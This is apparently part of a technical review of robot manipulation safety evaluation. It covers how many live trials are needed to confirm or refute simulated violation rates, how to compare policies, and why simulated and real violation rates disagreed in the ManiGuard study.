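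Live trials can also show that a simulator overestimates violations, if the simulated rate is high. A policy with a live rate of 20 per cent would have no violations in 20 trials only 1.2 per cent of the time, so that result would show that a simulated rate of 20 per cent was too high. It would not refute a simulated rate of 10 per cent, since a policy with that live rate would have no violations in 20 trials 12 per cent of the time.

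A few live trials can be enough to refute a claim, as an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues shows. One of their shirt-folding policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting arrangements of the shirt. After the laboratory was reorganised, the team ran it eight more times from the same arrangements, and it failed every time. If nothing had changed, a split this uneven would have had a probability of about 0.2 per cent. The example also shows how easily the assumption of a constant success rate can fail. Pooling the two sessions would have given a rate of 13 in 28, which describes neither session.

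### Confirming a match takes hundreds

The lack of a significant difference between simulated and live rates doesn't show that the two agree, though many studies conclude that it does. Suppose the simulated rate is 10 per cent and the robot commits four violations in 20 live trials. If the live rate were also 10 per cent, four or more violations would occur 13 per cent of the time, so the difference is not significant. But the exact interval for the live rate runs from 5.7 to 43.7 per cent. A study with fewer trials would be even less likely to find a significant difference, and so more likely to report agreement.

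An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the simulated and live rates differ by at least the margin, and finds them equivalent only if the live data are strong enough to reject that assumption. For a simulated rate of 10 per cent and a margin of five points, the data must rule out both a live rate of 5 per cent or less and one of 15 per cent or more, each at the 5 per cent level. To check this, the developer calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the live rate, which leaves 5 per cent on each side, and sees whether it lies entirely between 5 and 15 per cent.

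The number of trials also depends on power, the chance that the test will confirm a match that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. If the live rate equals the simulated rate *p*, and the simulated rate is known precisely, the required number is approximately:

***n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / margin²**

The first number comes from the 5 per cent error allowed on each side. The second comes from the 20 per cent chance of missing a true match, split equally between observed rates that are too high and too low. For *p* = 0.10 and a margin of 0.05, the result is 8.57 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 310 live trials. The expected number of violations is 31, and a count between 24 and 37 confirms the match. An exact version of the test needs slightly more.

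With fewer than about 100 trials, this test cannot succeed even if the observed live rate exactly matches the simulated rate of 10 per cent. For example, two violations in 20 trials give an exact 90 per cent interval of 1.8 to 28.3 per cent.

Halving the margin from 5 points to 2.5 quadruples the number of trials needed, to about 1,230. The figure of 310 is optimistic because it assumes that the two rates are identical. If the true live rate is 12 per cent, well inside the 5-point margin, 310 trials would confirm the match only about half the time. Restoring the power to 80 per cent would take about 725 trials.

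Running too few simulated rollouts can also raise the number of live trials needed. Uncertainty about the simulated rate adds only about ten live trials if the developer runs 10,000 rollouts, but with 1,000 the developer would need about 445 live trials in total.

For safety, it is often enough to show that the robot does not do much worse live than in simulation. Showing that the live violation rate is less than five percentage points above a simulated rate of 10 per cent takes about 220 trials. For a simulated rate of 2 per cent, it takes about 110 trials, with no more than three violations allowed. A developer who needs only this one-sided claim should say so in advance and should not describe the result as agreement in level, since the live rate could be much lower than the simulated one.

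The 500 live trials in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* come close to fully confirming the simulated unsafe rate of 0.9 per cent. If four of them were unsafe, the 90 per cent interval for the live rate runs from about 0.3 to 1.8 per cent. A developer who had fixed a margin of one percentage point beforehand could call this a match, provided that the trials were independent and the simulated rate was precise. Small margins are feasible when violations are rare, because the count varies less from one study to the next.

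### Which of two policies is safer

To test whether one policy has a lower live violation rate than another, developers need a number of trials for each:

***n* per policy = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates. The value 1.96 applies because either policy could be safer, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power. Distinguishing rates of 10 and 20 per cent takes about 200 trials per policy, while 20 and 40 per cent takes about 80. Differences of the same size are harder to detect when the rates are near 50 per cent, where counts vary most, so distinguishing 40 from 50 per cent would take almost 390 trials per policy. Testing both policies from the same starting situations can reduce these numbers.

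Choosing between two policies takes fewer trials than proving that the choice was right. If the policies have violation rates of 10 and 20 per cent and each gets 20 trials, the safer one has fewer violations about 75 per cent of the time. The two tie 12 per cent of the time, and the less safe one has fewer violations in the remaining 13 per cent. These odds are reasonable for a developer who must pick one policy for further work, but they are poor grounds for telling users that one robot is safer than another.

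The pancake policies show the same uncertainty in real data. Policy A completed the task in 15 of 18 trials and policy B in 11 of 17. Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.11 that B is the better policy, assuming all success rates were equally likely before the trials. Ten times as many trials with the same percentages would have removed practically all doubt. The evidence that B collides more often is even weaker. A had no collisions and B had two, but if their collision rates were equal, two collisions would both be B's 23 per cent of the time.

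Vincent and colleagues use a stricter test, in which they calculate an upper bound for one policy's violation rate and a lower bound for the other's, each with 97.5 per cent confidence, and declare a winner only if the upper bound is below the lower one. For violation rates of 10 and 20 per cent, this test would take about 320 trials per policy instead of 200. It also gives the developer a limit on each policy's own rate, which a direct test of the difference doesn't provide. That limit is often worth the extra trials when the developer has to meet a safety requirement.

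Testing several policies and keeping the best can make the upper bound on the violation rate too low. Suppose ten policies each have a true violation rate of 15 per cent and get 20 trials each. Any one policy has only a 3.9 per cent chance of finishing without a violation, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 33 per cent. The developer would probably choose that policy and report an upper bound of 14 per cent, which is below its true rate. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager therefore require a correction whenever the same data are used both to select a policy and to bound its violation rate. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5 per cent chance of error among the candidates. With ten candidates, each policy then needs 104 trials without a violation, instead of 59, for an upper bound of 5 per cent. Alternatively, the developer can select a policy first and then test only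 that one with new trials.

Studies of whether simulated and live rates put policies in the same order often compare many policies and report a correlation between the two rates. The precision of that correlation depends mainly on how many policies or matched cells it covers. For Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.09 across twelve cells, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval runs from −0.51 to 0.63, so their result does not exclude a moderately strong relationship. For the nine navigation policies of Kadian and colleagues, the correlation of 0.844 with sliding turned off has an interval from 0.41 to 0.97. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning-based methods for robot hands, reports that even with 100 matched pairs, a correlation of 0.70 has an interval from 0.58 to 0.79. Running more trials per policy makes each rate more accurate but does not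 replace testing a wider range of policies.

### Seeing the same kinds of failure

Checking that the same types of failure occur live and in simulation can take fewer trials, because the developer first needs to see each type only once. By the formula for clean records, a failure that occurs in 10 per cent of trials has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 29 trials. The same chance takes 59 trials for a failure that occurs in 5 per cent, and 299 for one that occurs in 1 per cent. If the gripper presses on the receiver's palm in 10 per cent of simulated rollouts but in none of 29 live trials, the simulated rate is probably too high.

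Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies that place an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 live trials and the other in 14, so their success rates were indistinguishable, but they failed in clearly different ways. In six of its seven failures, the first policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second picked the bar up every time, but in its six failures it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. If both policies had the same mix of failures, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 0.5 per cent. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence for a difference, because the categories describe failures that the team had already seen. Defining the categories before the trials would avoid this problem.

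### Repeated trials with the same people

Developers can learn less from repeating trials with the same person than from testing new people. How much less depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how alike repeated trials with one person are. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than trials with different people, and if ρ is 1, every trial with the same person has the same result.

Suppose *k* people each take part in *m* trials. A single trial, scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Each pair of trials with the same person adds a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*), because their results tend to go together. Adding these terms gives the variance of the observed violation rate:

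**variance = *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / (*km*)**

With *n* independent trials, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the rate equally well:

**effective sample size = *km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]**

With six people, ten trials each and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 60/3.7, or about 16 independent trials. More trials per person would add little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed *k*/ρ, which is 20 for six people. If all 60 trials were free of violations, the simple formula would put the upper bound on the violation rate at 4.9 per cent, but using the effective sample size raises it to about 17 per cent.

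A ρ of 0.3 means that violation rates differ greatly between people. With an average rate of 10 per cent, it would arise if about 27 per cent of people had a violation in 37 per cent of their handovers and everyone else had none. A study with six people would have a 15 per cent chance of including nobody from the first group. It would then record no violations, however many handovers each person did.

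The same number of trials gives more information when it is spread over more people. With ρ = 0.3, 60 trials are equivalent to 27 independent ones if 12 people do five each, and to 46 if 30 people do two each. Zhang and colleagues ran 150 live trials for each method with 30 people, which would be equivalent to about 68. The 120 pilot handovers in *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds* came from only two people and would be equivalent to about six. That last figure may be too low, because the two participants held the objects in set poses and so had less room to differ.

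Developers rarely know ρ before a study, and six people are too few to estimate it well. They can instead calculate the effective sample size for several plausible values of ρ. For six people with ten trials each, it is about 41 if ρ is 0.05, 32 if ρ is 0.1 and 11 if ρ is 0.5. ρ also depends on who the participants are.

Repeated trials with the same person also weaken evidence that the violation rate is higher than in simulation. Suppose the three violations in 20 trials came from only two people, with ten trials each. If 6 per cent of people had violations in 31 per cent of their handovers and the rest had none, the average rate would be 2 per cent, as in the simulation. The chance of three or more violations would then be about 8 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent if the trials were independent. A developer who finds three violations should therefore check whether they all happened with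 the same person.

Objects and starting positions cause the same problem in trials without people. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding test, both policies succeeded every time from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Repeating those three arrangements would have raised both success rates without revealing anything new. Abuelsamen applies this to claims about unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of trials. An estimate accurate to within ten percentage points can take about 93 different objects.

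### Published advice and practice

Abuelsamen found that 89 of the 113 methods in the survey were tested on a physical robot, but 19 of those papers do not state how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the most common is ten and the median is 15. A policy with no violations in ten trials could still have a violation rate of 26 per cent, and one with none in 15 trials could have a rate of 18 per cent. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* uses five live trials per combination, so a single combination with no violations could still have a rate of 45 per cent.

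Kress-Gazit and colleagues give advice on procedure but set no minimum number of trials. They recommend that researchers:

- write detailed success criteria before the trials and have someone else judge the results
- start the policies from matching situations, and alternate them without telling the evaluator which one is running
- report counts, because a percentage alone does not reveal how much evidence there is
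- record specific events, such as collisions, as well as overall success.

A study that reports only success rates cannot provide a violation rate, however many trials it includes. In the energy-bar test, for example, a trial counted as a success even if the robot hit something else on the way. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark with 120 household tasks, logs wrong-object grasps and unintended collisions separately from success.

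*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, recommends fixing confidence intervals and stopping rules in advance when trials are limited. It also recommends that studies state how they treat retries, because success after several attempts is a weaker result than success on the first. Retries matter for violations too, since each one gives the robot another chance to touch the person.

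Explicit numbers are less common. Abuelsamen reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute used 50 live and 200 simulated rollouts for each policy, task and condition. If 50 trials produce no violations, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is 5.8 per cent. With 50 trials per policy, a comparison has 80 per cent power to distinguish a violation rate of 10 per cent from one of 32 per cent, but less power to distinguish 10 per cent from 20 per cent.

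Abuelsamen proposes 100 live trials for each rate. This number comes from the width of the Wilson interval, a common approximation that is usually narrower than the exact interval but does not guarantee 95 per cent confidence. When the rate is near 50 per cent, where the interval is widest, estimating it to within 20 points takes 21 trials, within 15 points takes 39, within ten points takes 93 and within five points takes 381. The standard was designed for success rates and is less suitable for violations, because an uncertainty of ten points matters little for a success rate of 80 per cent but a great deal for a violation rate of 5 per cent.

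The proposal is also demanding by current standards. Abuelsamen estimates that a full comparison of two policies on three tasks, including unfamiliar objects, would take 942 live trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. With people, recruitment is likely to be the greater burden. At ten trials per person and ρ = 0.3, confirming a match at a rate of 10 per cent would take about 115 participants. It would take at least 93 however many times each person repeated the task.

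The table gives the main results at 95 per cent confidence and, where power applies, about 80 per cent power. The last column assumes ten trials per person, ρ = 0.3 and separate participants for each policy. For the rows that depend on observing no violations, the effective sample size is only a rough guide and is slightly conservative.

| Claim about live trials | Independent trials | People, at ten trials each |
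|---|---|---|
| The simulated rate of 2% is wrong (true live rate 20%) | 20, with three or more violations | 8 |
| A failure that occurs in 10% of trials will appear at least once | 29 | 11 |
| The violation rate is below 5% | 59, with no violations | 22 |
| One policy is safer than another (20% against 40%) | about 80 per policy | 30 per policy |
| One policy is safer than another (10% against 20%) | about 200 per policy | 74 per policy |
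| The live rate is less than 5 points above a simulated 10% | about 220 | 82 |
| The violation rate is below 1% | 299, with no violations | 111 |
| The live rate is within 5 points of a simulated 10% | about 310 | 115 |

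## Matched experiments in simulation and on the robot

In a matched experiment, researchers run the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and on the robot, then compare the success or violation rates. Most of these experiments involve only a robot, a table and some objects, with no human participants. Most also count successes instead of violations, and simulated and live success rates often agree fairly well. Peng and colleagues counted both in the same rollouts of their benchmark, ManiGuard, and found that simulated and live rates agreed far less well for violations than for successes.

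### Two measures of agreement

The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how close the points lie to a straight line when researchers plot live rates against simulated ones. If *x* is a policy's simulated rate, *y* is its live rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then:

***r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]**

The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 if they have no linear relationship.

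The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how badly a simulator misorders policies. A violation is a pair of policies that simulation ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, researchers take the largest difference in live rates among the violations that involve it. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, and it is 0 if simulation orders every pair correctly. Swapping a good policy with a bad one raises it much more than swapping two that perform almost equally well on the robot.

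Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 80, 60 and 50 per cent of live trials, and in 70, 40 and 45 per cent of simulated rollouts. The simulation wrongly ranks C above B, although B does 10 points better on the robot. A is ranked correctly and contributes 0 to the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), while B and C contribute 0.10 each, so the MMRV is 0.20/3, or about 0.07. The correlation is 0.88. Both figures look good, but a developer who used the simulation to choose between B and C would pick the worse policy.

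### Correlation studies since 2024

In 2019, Kadian and colleagues judged a navigation simulator by the correlation between simulated and live success. In 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues applied the paired approach to robot arms with SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes, and introduced the MMRV. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, they identified differences in how the scene looks and in how the robot responds to commands as the main obstacles.

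The same study retested SIMPLER alongside two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, using its five vision-language-action policies. Each policy's live success rate under one type of disturbance comes from about 45 trials, five on each of nine tasks. The average correlation with live success was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM, and the MMRV was 0.128, 0.060 and 0.030, respectively. The SIMPLER results come from new tasks, not the scenes that Li and colleagues originally matched.

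The averages hide large differences between conditions, and a simulator that predicts the live ranking under one type of change can fail to predict it under another. When the team reworded the instructions, VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the ranking on the robot exactly. When the team changed the lighting and image quality, the rank correlation between the two rankings was zero. Rank correlation, also called Spearman correlation, applies the formula above to ranks instead of rates.

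Briefly fine-tuning the policies on simulated data from REALM raised the average rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.70 to 0.875 and halved the MMRV. A likely reason is that an unadapted policy can fail in simulation merely because the images look unfamiliar, which has little to do with its ability on the robot. Too much fine-tuning reduced agreement, apparently because the policies began to repeat fixed movements. The method suits ranking policies but is riskier for estimating a violation rate, because the fine-tuned policy tested in simulation is no longer quite the one that runs on the robot.

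Newer systems build the simulator from the workspace. Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (*DREAM*, 2026) reconstructed a table and its surroundings from a short video. They tested three policies on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and putting two pieces of fruit on a plate, with 15 live trials per policy and task. The correlations between simulated and live results were 0.98 and 0.99, and the MMRV was 0 for both tasks.

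Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, also start from a video but cover harder tasks, including some that need two arms. They ran five general-purpose policies on four easier tasks, and three policies with task-specific training on three harder ones. The average correlation was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018. PolaRiS, an earlier system of the same type, had an average correlation at least 0.59 lower in the same comparison. It does better when developers first fine-tune the policies on its simulated data. Scoring each step of a task separately raised SimFoundry's average correlation from 0.90 to 0.95, because one difficult step can determine whether a long task succeeds.

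*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model instead of a physics engine. The model generates what the robot's cameras would show after each action, and the policy responds to those images. Starting from the opening images of live trials in RoboArena, a large public comparison of robot policies, the team generated 4,186 rollouts for eight policies. A vision-language model graded each video for progress on a scale from 0 to 5. The correlation between these grades and RoboArena's live ranking scores was 0.989, and it rose as the team included more rollouts. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a strong correlation for a learned video simulator, on tasks that include ropes and piles of small objects.

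### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation depends on both how much the policies differ and how accurate the simulator is. In the invented example below, the simulator's errors are the same in both rows. It overstates the first policy's success rate by 10 points and understates the second's by 10 and the third's by 5.

| | Live success rates | Simulated success rates | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
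| Very different policies | 10%, 50%, 90% | 20%, 40%, 85% | 0.98 |
| Similar policies | 45%, 50%, 55% | 55%, 40%, 50% | −0.33 |

Researchers often deliberately include both weak and strong policies. Sato and colleagues, for example, trained one of their three policies from scratch to cover a wider range of performance. This is a sensible way to test whether simulation results can separate good policies from bad ones, but a developer usually has to choose between similar policies, such as two versions from successive weeks of training. The correlation between simulated and real performance could be much lower among similar policies.

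Three policies is also a very small sample. If simulated and live rates were unrelated, three policies would still produce a correlation of 0.9 or more about 14 per cent of the time, and simulation would rank them correctly one time in six. The usual formula for a confidence interval around a correlation needs at least four policies. For five policies and a correlation of 0.911, the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.99. For eight policies and a correlation of 0.989, as in RoboWorld, it runs from 0.94 to almost 1, which is good evidence that the simulator separates those eight.

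The correlation and the MMRV also stay the same if every simulated rate is off by the same number of points. In DREAM, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below live success in five of the six combinations of policy and task, and equal to it in the sixth. With 15 live trials, a gap of that size is only one or two successes, so any single gap could be due to chance, but the consistent direction suggests that the simulator is harder than the robot's workspace. Multiplying every simulated rate by the same factor would also leave the correlation unchanged. If three policies had violation rates of 2, 4 and 6 per cent in simulation and 12, 24 and 36 per cent on the robot, the correlation would be exactly 1 and the MMRV 0.

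A simulator that underestimates success does little harm when a developer is using it to rank policies by success. But if it underestimates violations by a constant factor of six, the developer could approve a policy whose real violations are several times the safety limit.

### Hazards that a success test can leave out

A simulator can predict success well without modelling everything the robot might damage. DREAM simulates physics only for the robot, the movable objects and a flat ground plane. The rest of the reconstructed workspace appears only in the camera images. If the arm swung into a shelf beside the table, it would pass through without the simulator recording a collision. The success rate could still be accurate, because a policy that puts a block into a bowl may rarely need to go near the shelf.

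SimFoundry gives objects solid shapes, but a vision-language model estimates their mass and friction from images. An error in a glass's mass may hardly affect whether the robot can put a marker into a cup next to it, but it matters more to whether the glass tips over when the gripper brushes it.

Objects in RoboWorld's generated videos sometimes behave impossibly, for example by disappearing. Jeon and colleagues therefore instruct the grading model to look for such errors in the wrist-camera images and to give credit for the progress the policy made before the error. This is a fair way to measure progress, but it would be harder to apply to violations, because a video in which a cup vanishes may also omit the collision that would have knocked it over.

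### ManiGuard's twelve matched cells

Peng and colleagues tested their three strongest fine-tuned policies, π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6, on two tasks. In the clutter task, the robot retrieves an item from among crowded tableware. In the shortened drawer task, it opens a drawer and clears the drawer's path. In both tasks, the robot must not drop or topple anything.

Both in simulation and on the robot, each of three policies attempted each of two tasks 30 times in the task's original scene and 30 times in changed scenes. In 15 of the changed rollouts the item looked different, and in the other 15 the objects stood in different places. This gives twelve matched cells, one for each combination of policy, task and scene type, with 360 simulated rollouts and 360 live trials in total. Simulated rollouts from the same starting point still differ, because the policies choose their movements partly at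 random and the simulator does not draw images identically each time. In one check, the first images from two runs with the same starting state and random seed differed in 39 per cent of one camera's pixels.

Success rates in simulation and on the robot agreed well. The policies completed the task in 131 of 360 simulated rollouts and 134 of 360 live trials, and the correlation across the twelve cells was 0.91. Within a cell, simulated and live success rates differed by about 10 percentage points on average. For safe success, which requires completing the task without a violation, the correlation was 0.88, and the three policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in the live trials for both tasks and both types of scene.

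Violation rates in simulation didn't match those on the robot. Violations occurred in 46 of the 360 simulated rollouts (13 per cent) and 123 of the 360 live trials (34 per cent). The average difference within a cell was about 28 percentage points, and the correlation was 0.09. The table gives the number of rollouts with a violation, out of 30 for each policy in each setting.

| Task and scene | π0.5: simulated / live | π0: simulated / live | GR00T: simulated / live | All three: simulated / live |
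|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 | 0 / 53 |
| Drawer, original | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 | 27 / 29 |
| Drawer, changed | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 | 19 / 37 |
| Total | 10 / 40 | 15 / 38 | 21 / 45 | 46 / 123 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the changed scenes. In the original scenes, 27 of 180 simulated rollouts and 33 of 180 live ones contained a violation. In the changed scenes, the simulated count fell to 19 of 180, while the live count rose to 90 of 180.

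The clutter task shows that a success rate can reveal little about safety. On the robot, the three policies together retrieved the item 50 times out of 90 in the original scene and 49 times out of 90 in the changed scenes. But safety violations rose from 4 to 53, and 28 of the 49 successes in the changed scenes included one. π0.5 retrieved the item in 27 of its 30 live trials in those scenes and broke the safety rule in 14 of those 27. Simulation got both results wrong, showing a clear drop in successes, from 57 to 41, and no violations.

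In the changed drawer scenes, simulation ranked the three policies by violation rate in the reverse of their order on the robot. GR00T had the most violations in simulation and the fewest on the robot. The MMRV for these violation rates is 0.44, compared with SimFoundry's average of 0.018 for success. Yet simulation ranked the same policies correctly by safe success. π0.5 had the most safe successes on the robot (5) and also the most violations (19). Peng and colleagues' conclusion that simulation predicts which policy is safer therefore holds only if "safer" means more likely to finish the task without a violation. A person standing next to the robot may care more about how often it knocks things over.

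Even the close totals for the original drawer scene, 27 and 29 violations, don't establish that the violation rates in simulation and on the robot match. π0.5 and π0 had fewer violations on the robot than in simulation, while GR00T had 21 on the robot and 12 in simulation, so the differences largely cancelled out. At a violation rate of 30 per cent, confirming a match within five percentage points would take about 720 live trials, and this scene had 90.

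Whether the same kinds of unsafe behaviour appear in simulation and on the robot also depends on the task. GR00T knocked over an object in both settings, which Peng and colleagues cite as evidence that unsafe behaviour carries over even though its frequency doesn't. It did not carry over in the clutter task, where the simulated rollouts contained no violations.

### How much the correlation of 0.09 shows

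Peng and colleagues write that simulated and live violation rates show no association at all. Twelve cells are too few for such a firm conclusion, since the interval around the correlation of 0.09 (about −0.5 to 0.6) also includes moderate correlations in either direction.

Chance variation within the cells does not explain the low correlation. Thirty rollouts give only a rough estimate of a cell's violation rate, and this noise weakens the correlation, but the differences between cells are much larger than the noise. Even unlimited rollouts in the same twelve cells would probably have raised the correlation only to about 0.10.

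A single correlation may also mix two patterns in the counts. The correlation between simulated and live violation rates is 0.79 across the six cells with original scenes and −0.80 across the six with changed scenes. This would make sense if the simulator is informative about the scene it copies but misleading once that scene changes. This reading is tentative because it comes from splitting the data after seeing them, and with only six cells in each group, the intervals around both correlations just include zero.

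The difference in violation rates is much more certain than the correlation. If the true rates were equal, chance could not plausibly produce 0 of 90 in simulation and 53 of 90 on the robot.

### Why more simulated rollouts would not have helped

From the 90 simulated rollouts in the changed clutter scenes alone, the developers could conclude that the simulated violation rate was below 3.3 per cent. In ManiGuard's main evaluation, the same three policies ran 2,475 simulated rollouts of the clutter task across 55 table arrangements, including changed ones, without a violation. If those rollouts were independent, the simulated rate was below about 0.12 per cent. The robot touched a task object in 2,318 of them, so the policies did not avoid violations merely by doing nothing.

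The live violation rate in the changed scenes was 59 per cent. Extra rollouts had lowered the upper bound on the simulated rate from 3.3 to 0.12 per cent, which measured the simulator's rate more precisely without bringing the estimate any closer to the live result.

Five live trials in changed scenes would have been more useful. They would have been enough to show the developers that the simulated rate was badly wrong. At a live rate of 59 per cent, five trials contain at least one violation about 99 per cent of the time. If the true rate had been as low as 0.12 per cent, the chance of seeing one would have been 0.6 per cent. Five trials in the original clutter scene would probably have shown no violations, since there were only 4 in 90 live trials there.

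### What could account for the mismatch

Peng and colleagues describe the comparison as an initial study, not a calibrated prediction of real-world safety, and they name several weaknesses. One is that violations in simulation were identified by a program, which they call a monitor, that checked the positions of objects at every step, while a human operator scored the live trials.

In these tasks, the monitor counts an object as dropped only if it ends up within about 5 centimetres of the floor, and as toppled only if it tilts by more than 45 degrees. A cup that slips out of the gripper and lands upright on the table counts as neither, but an operator might reasonably call it dropped.

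A strict operator cannot be the whole explanation, because the operator recorded only 4 violations in 90 live trials in the original clutter scene. The difference in scoring matters if the changed scenes made borderline events more common, which may also have happened in simulation. The policies failed to retrieve the item in 33 of 90 simulated rollouts in the original scene and 49 of 90 in the changed ones, and the monitor recorded all of these failures as safe. Some may have been drops onto the table. The team could easily test this by having the operator score videos of the simulated rollouts with the criteria from the live trials.

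The simulator may also make violations in the clutter task nearly impossible. SmolVLA, the weakest fine-tuned policy in the main evaluation, touched a task object in 676 clutter rollouts and retrieved the item in only 162 of them, yet the monitor recorded no drops or topples. In the full drawer task, the same policy had a violation in about 60 per cent of the rollouts in which it touched something, so a complete absence of violations on a crowded table is surprising. The thresholds for a violation could be too lenient, or the objects could be too stable in the simulator's physics. The simulator also assists grasping in some tasks. If it did so in the clutter task, it may have held objects in the gripper that would have slipped out of the real one.

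The simulated and real scenes were only approximately matched. Success still agreed well between them, so a general lack of realism is not enough to explain the result. The mismatch could explain it only by affecting violations more than success, which is quite possible. If two cups stand a centimetre closer together on the real table, the gripper can still reach the right one but is more likely to hit its neighbour. A single mistake is also enough for a violation, even if the policy corrects it and goes on to succeed.

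The changes may also have differed in size between the simulated and live tests. In ManiGuard's example of a changed clutter scene, the simulated objects move by about 2.5 centimetres. If the operator moved the real objects further, the live test was harder. The counts combine trials with moved objects and trials with a recoloured item, so it's unclear from them which change caused the violations.

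The policies may also have differed in how often they began the task, which the matched results do not record. In the drawer task on the robot, GR00T's violations fell from 21 in the original scene to 4 in the changed ones, while its failures without a violation rose from 8 to 25. It may have become more careful, but it is at least as likely that it often failed to reach the objects. The engaged violation rate would settle which explanation is right.

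Another weakness is that all 180 live trials of each task used one physical scene, varying only the item's appearance and the objects' positions. This limits how far the results apply, although it does not explain the mismatch. The violation rates describe those two scenes well, but other tables and drawers much less well. The gap between simulation and the robot could be smaller or larger in other scenes.

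For the changed clutter scenes, it seems most likely that the policies became clumsier on the robot and that the simulator either did not reproduce the resulting drops and collisions or did not count them. The published counts cannot separate these two possibilities. The difference matters to anyone improving the simulator, since a scoring rule takes minutes to change and contact physics may take months. Either problem would have had the same effect on a developer who relied on the simulated violation rate.

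### Other comparisons of safety

Safety tests are less likely than tests of task success to include a real robot. Peng and colleagues compare ManiGuard with six other benchmarks for safe manipulation. Four of the six have no live tests, while RedVLA and OopsieVerse have at least some.

According to Peng and colleagues, OopsieVerse (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) instead defines violations by the damage that the simulator calculates, and its physics covers contact, fluids and heat. A measure of damage could help with agreement in kind, because it can distinguish a cup that the gripper nudges from one that it smashes. However, checking whether a cup has fallen over requires only its final position, while estimating damage requires realistic contact forces, which rigid-body simulators often get wrong.

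Simulated and live safety rates can be close when a task involves less contact, as they were for the wheeled robot in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. Its task was to avoid touching anything, so the simulator had to predict the robot's path but not the effects of a collision. A robot arm on a crowded table has to touch some objects and avoid others, often a few centimetres apart.

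## Methods that get more from few live trials

Confirming that a live violation rate is within five percentage points of a simulated rate of 10 per cent takes about 310 live trials, and few laboratories can run that many. Developers can use fewer if they compare two policies from the same starting situations, stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, or use simulated rollouts to make a live estimate more precise. The reduction depends on the task. Most of these methods also assume that trials are independent, which is often untrue when people take part.

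### Testing both policies from the same starts

Some starting situations, such as a cup at the edge of the robot's reach, may be hard for any policy. If two policies get different starts, one may look safer only because its starts were easier. Running both policies from every start prevents this.

Suppose developers run policies A and B once each from 40 starting situations:

| | Violation by B | No violation by B | Total |
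|---|---|---|---|
| Violation by A | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| No violation by A | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Total | 13 | 27 | 40 |

A has a violation rate of 52.5 per cent and B one of 32.5 per cent. The 12 starts where both had a violation and the 18 where neither did give no reason to prefer one policy. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the ten starts where the policies differ. If the policies were equally safe, each of these ten would be as likely to go against A as against B, like a coin toss. Ten tosses give at least nine heads in 11 of 1,024 equally likely sequences, and at least nine tails in another 11:

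**p-value = (11 + 11) / 1,024 ≈ 0.02**

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if there were no real difference, and here it is below the usual limit of 0.05.

Ignoring the pairing would mean comparing 21 violations in 40 trials with 13 in 40. The usual approximate test then gives a p-value of about 0.07 and an exact test about 0.11, so the 80 live trials are convincing only if the analysis uses the pairing.

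The gain comes from the covariance, which measures how far the two policies tend to have violations from the same starts:

**variance of the difference = [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B) − 2 × covariance] / number of starts**

In the example, the first two terms sum to 0.469 and the covariance is 0.129, so pairing reduces the numerator by 55 per cent, to 0.210. At these rates, the exact paired test needs about 50 starts to reach 80 per cent power, while the developers would need about 90 trials per policy with separate starts. If the starting situation made no difference to either policy, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not reduce the number of trials needed.

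Pairing works only if developers can closely reproduce a trial's starting conditions. They should also vary which policy goes first, in case the robot warms up or the object shifts during the session.

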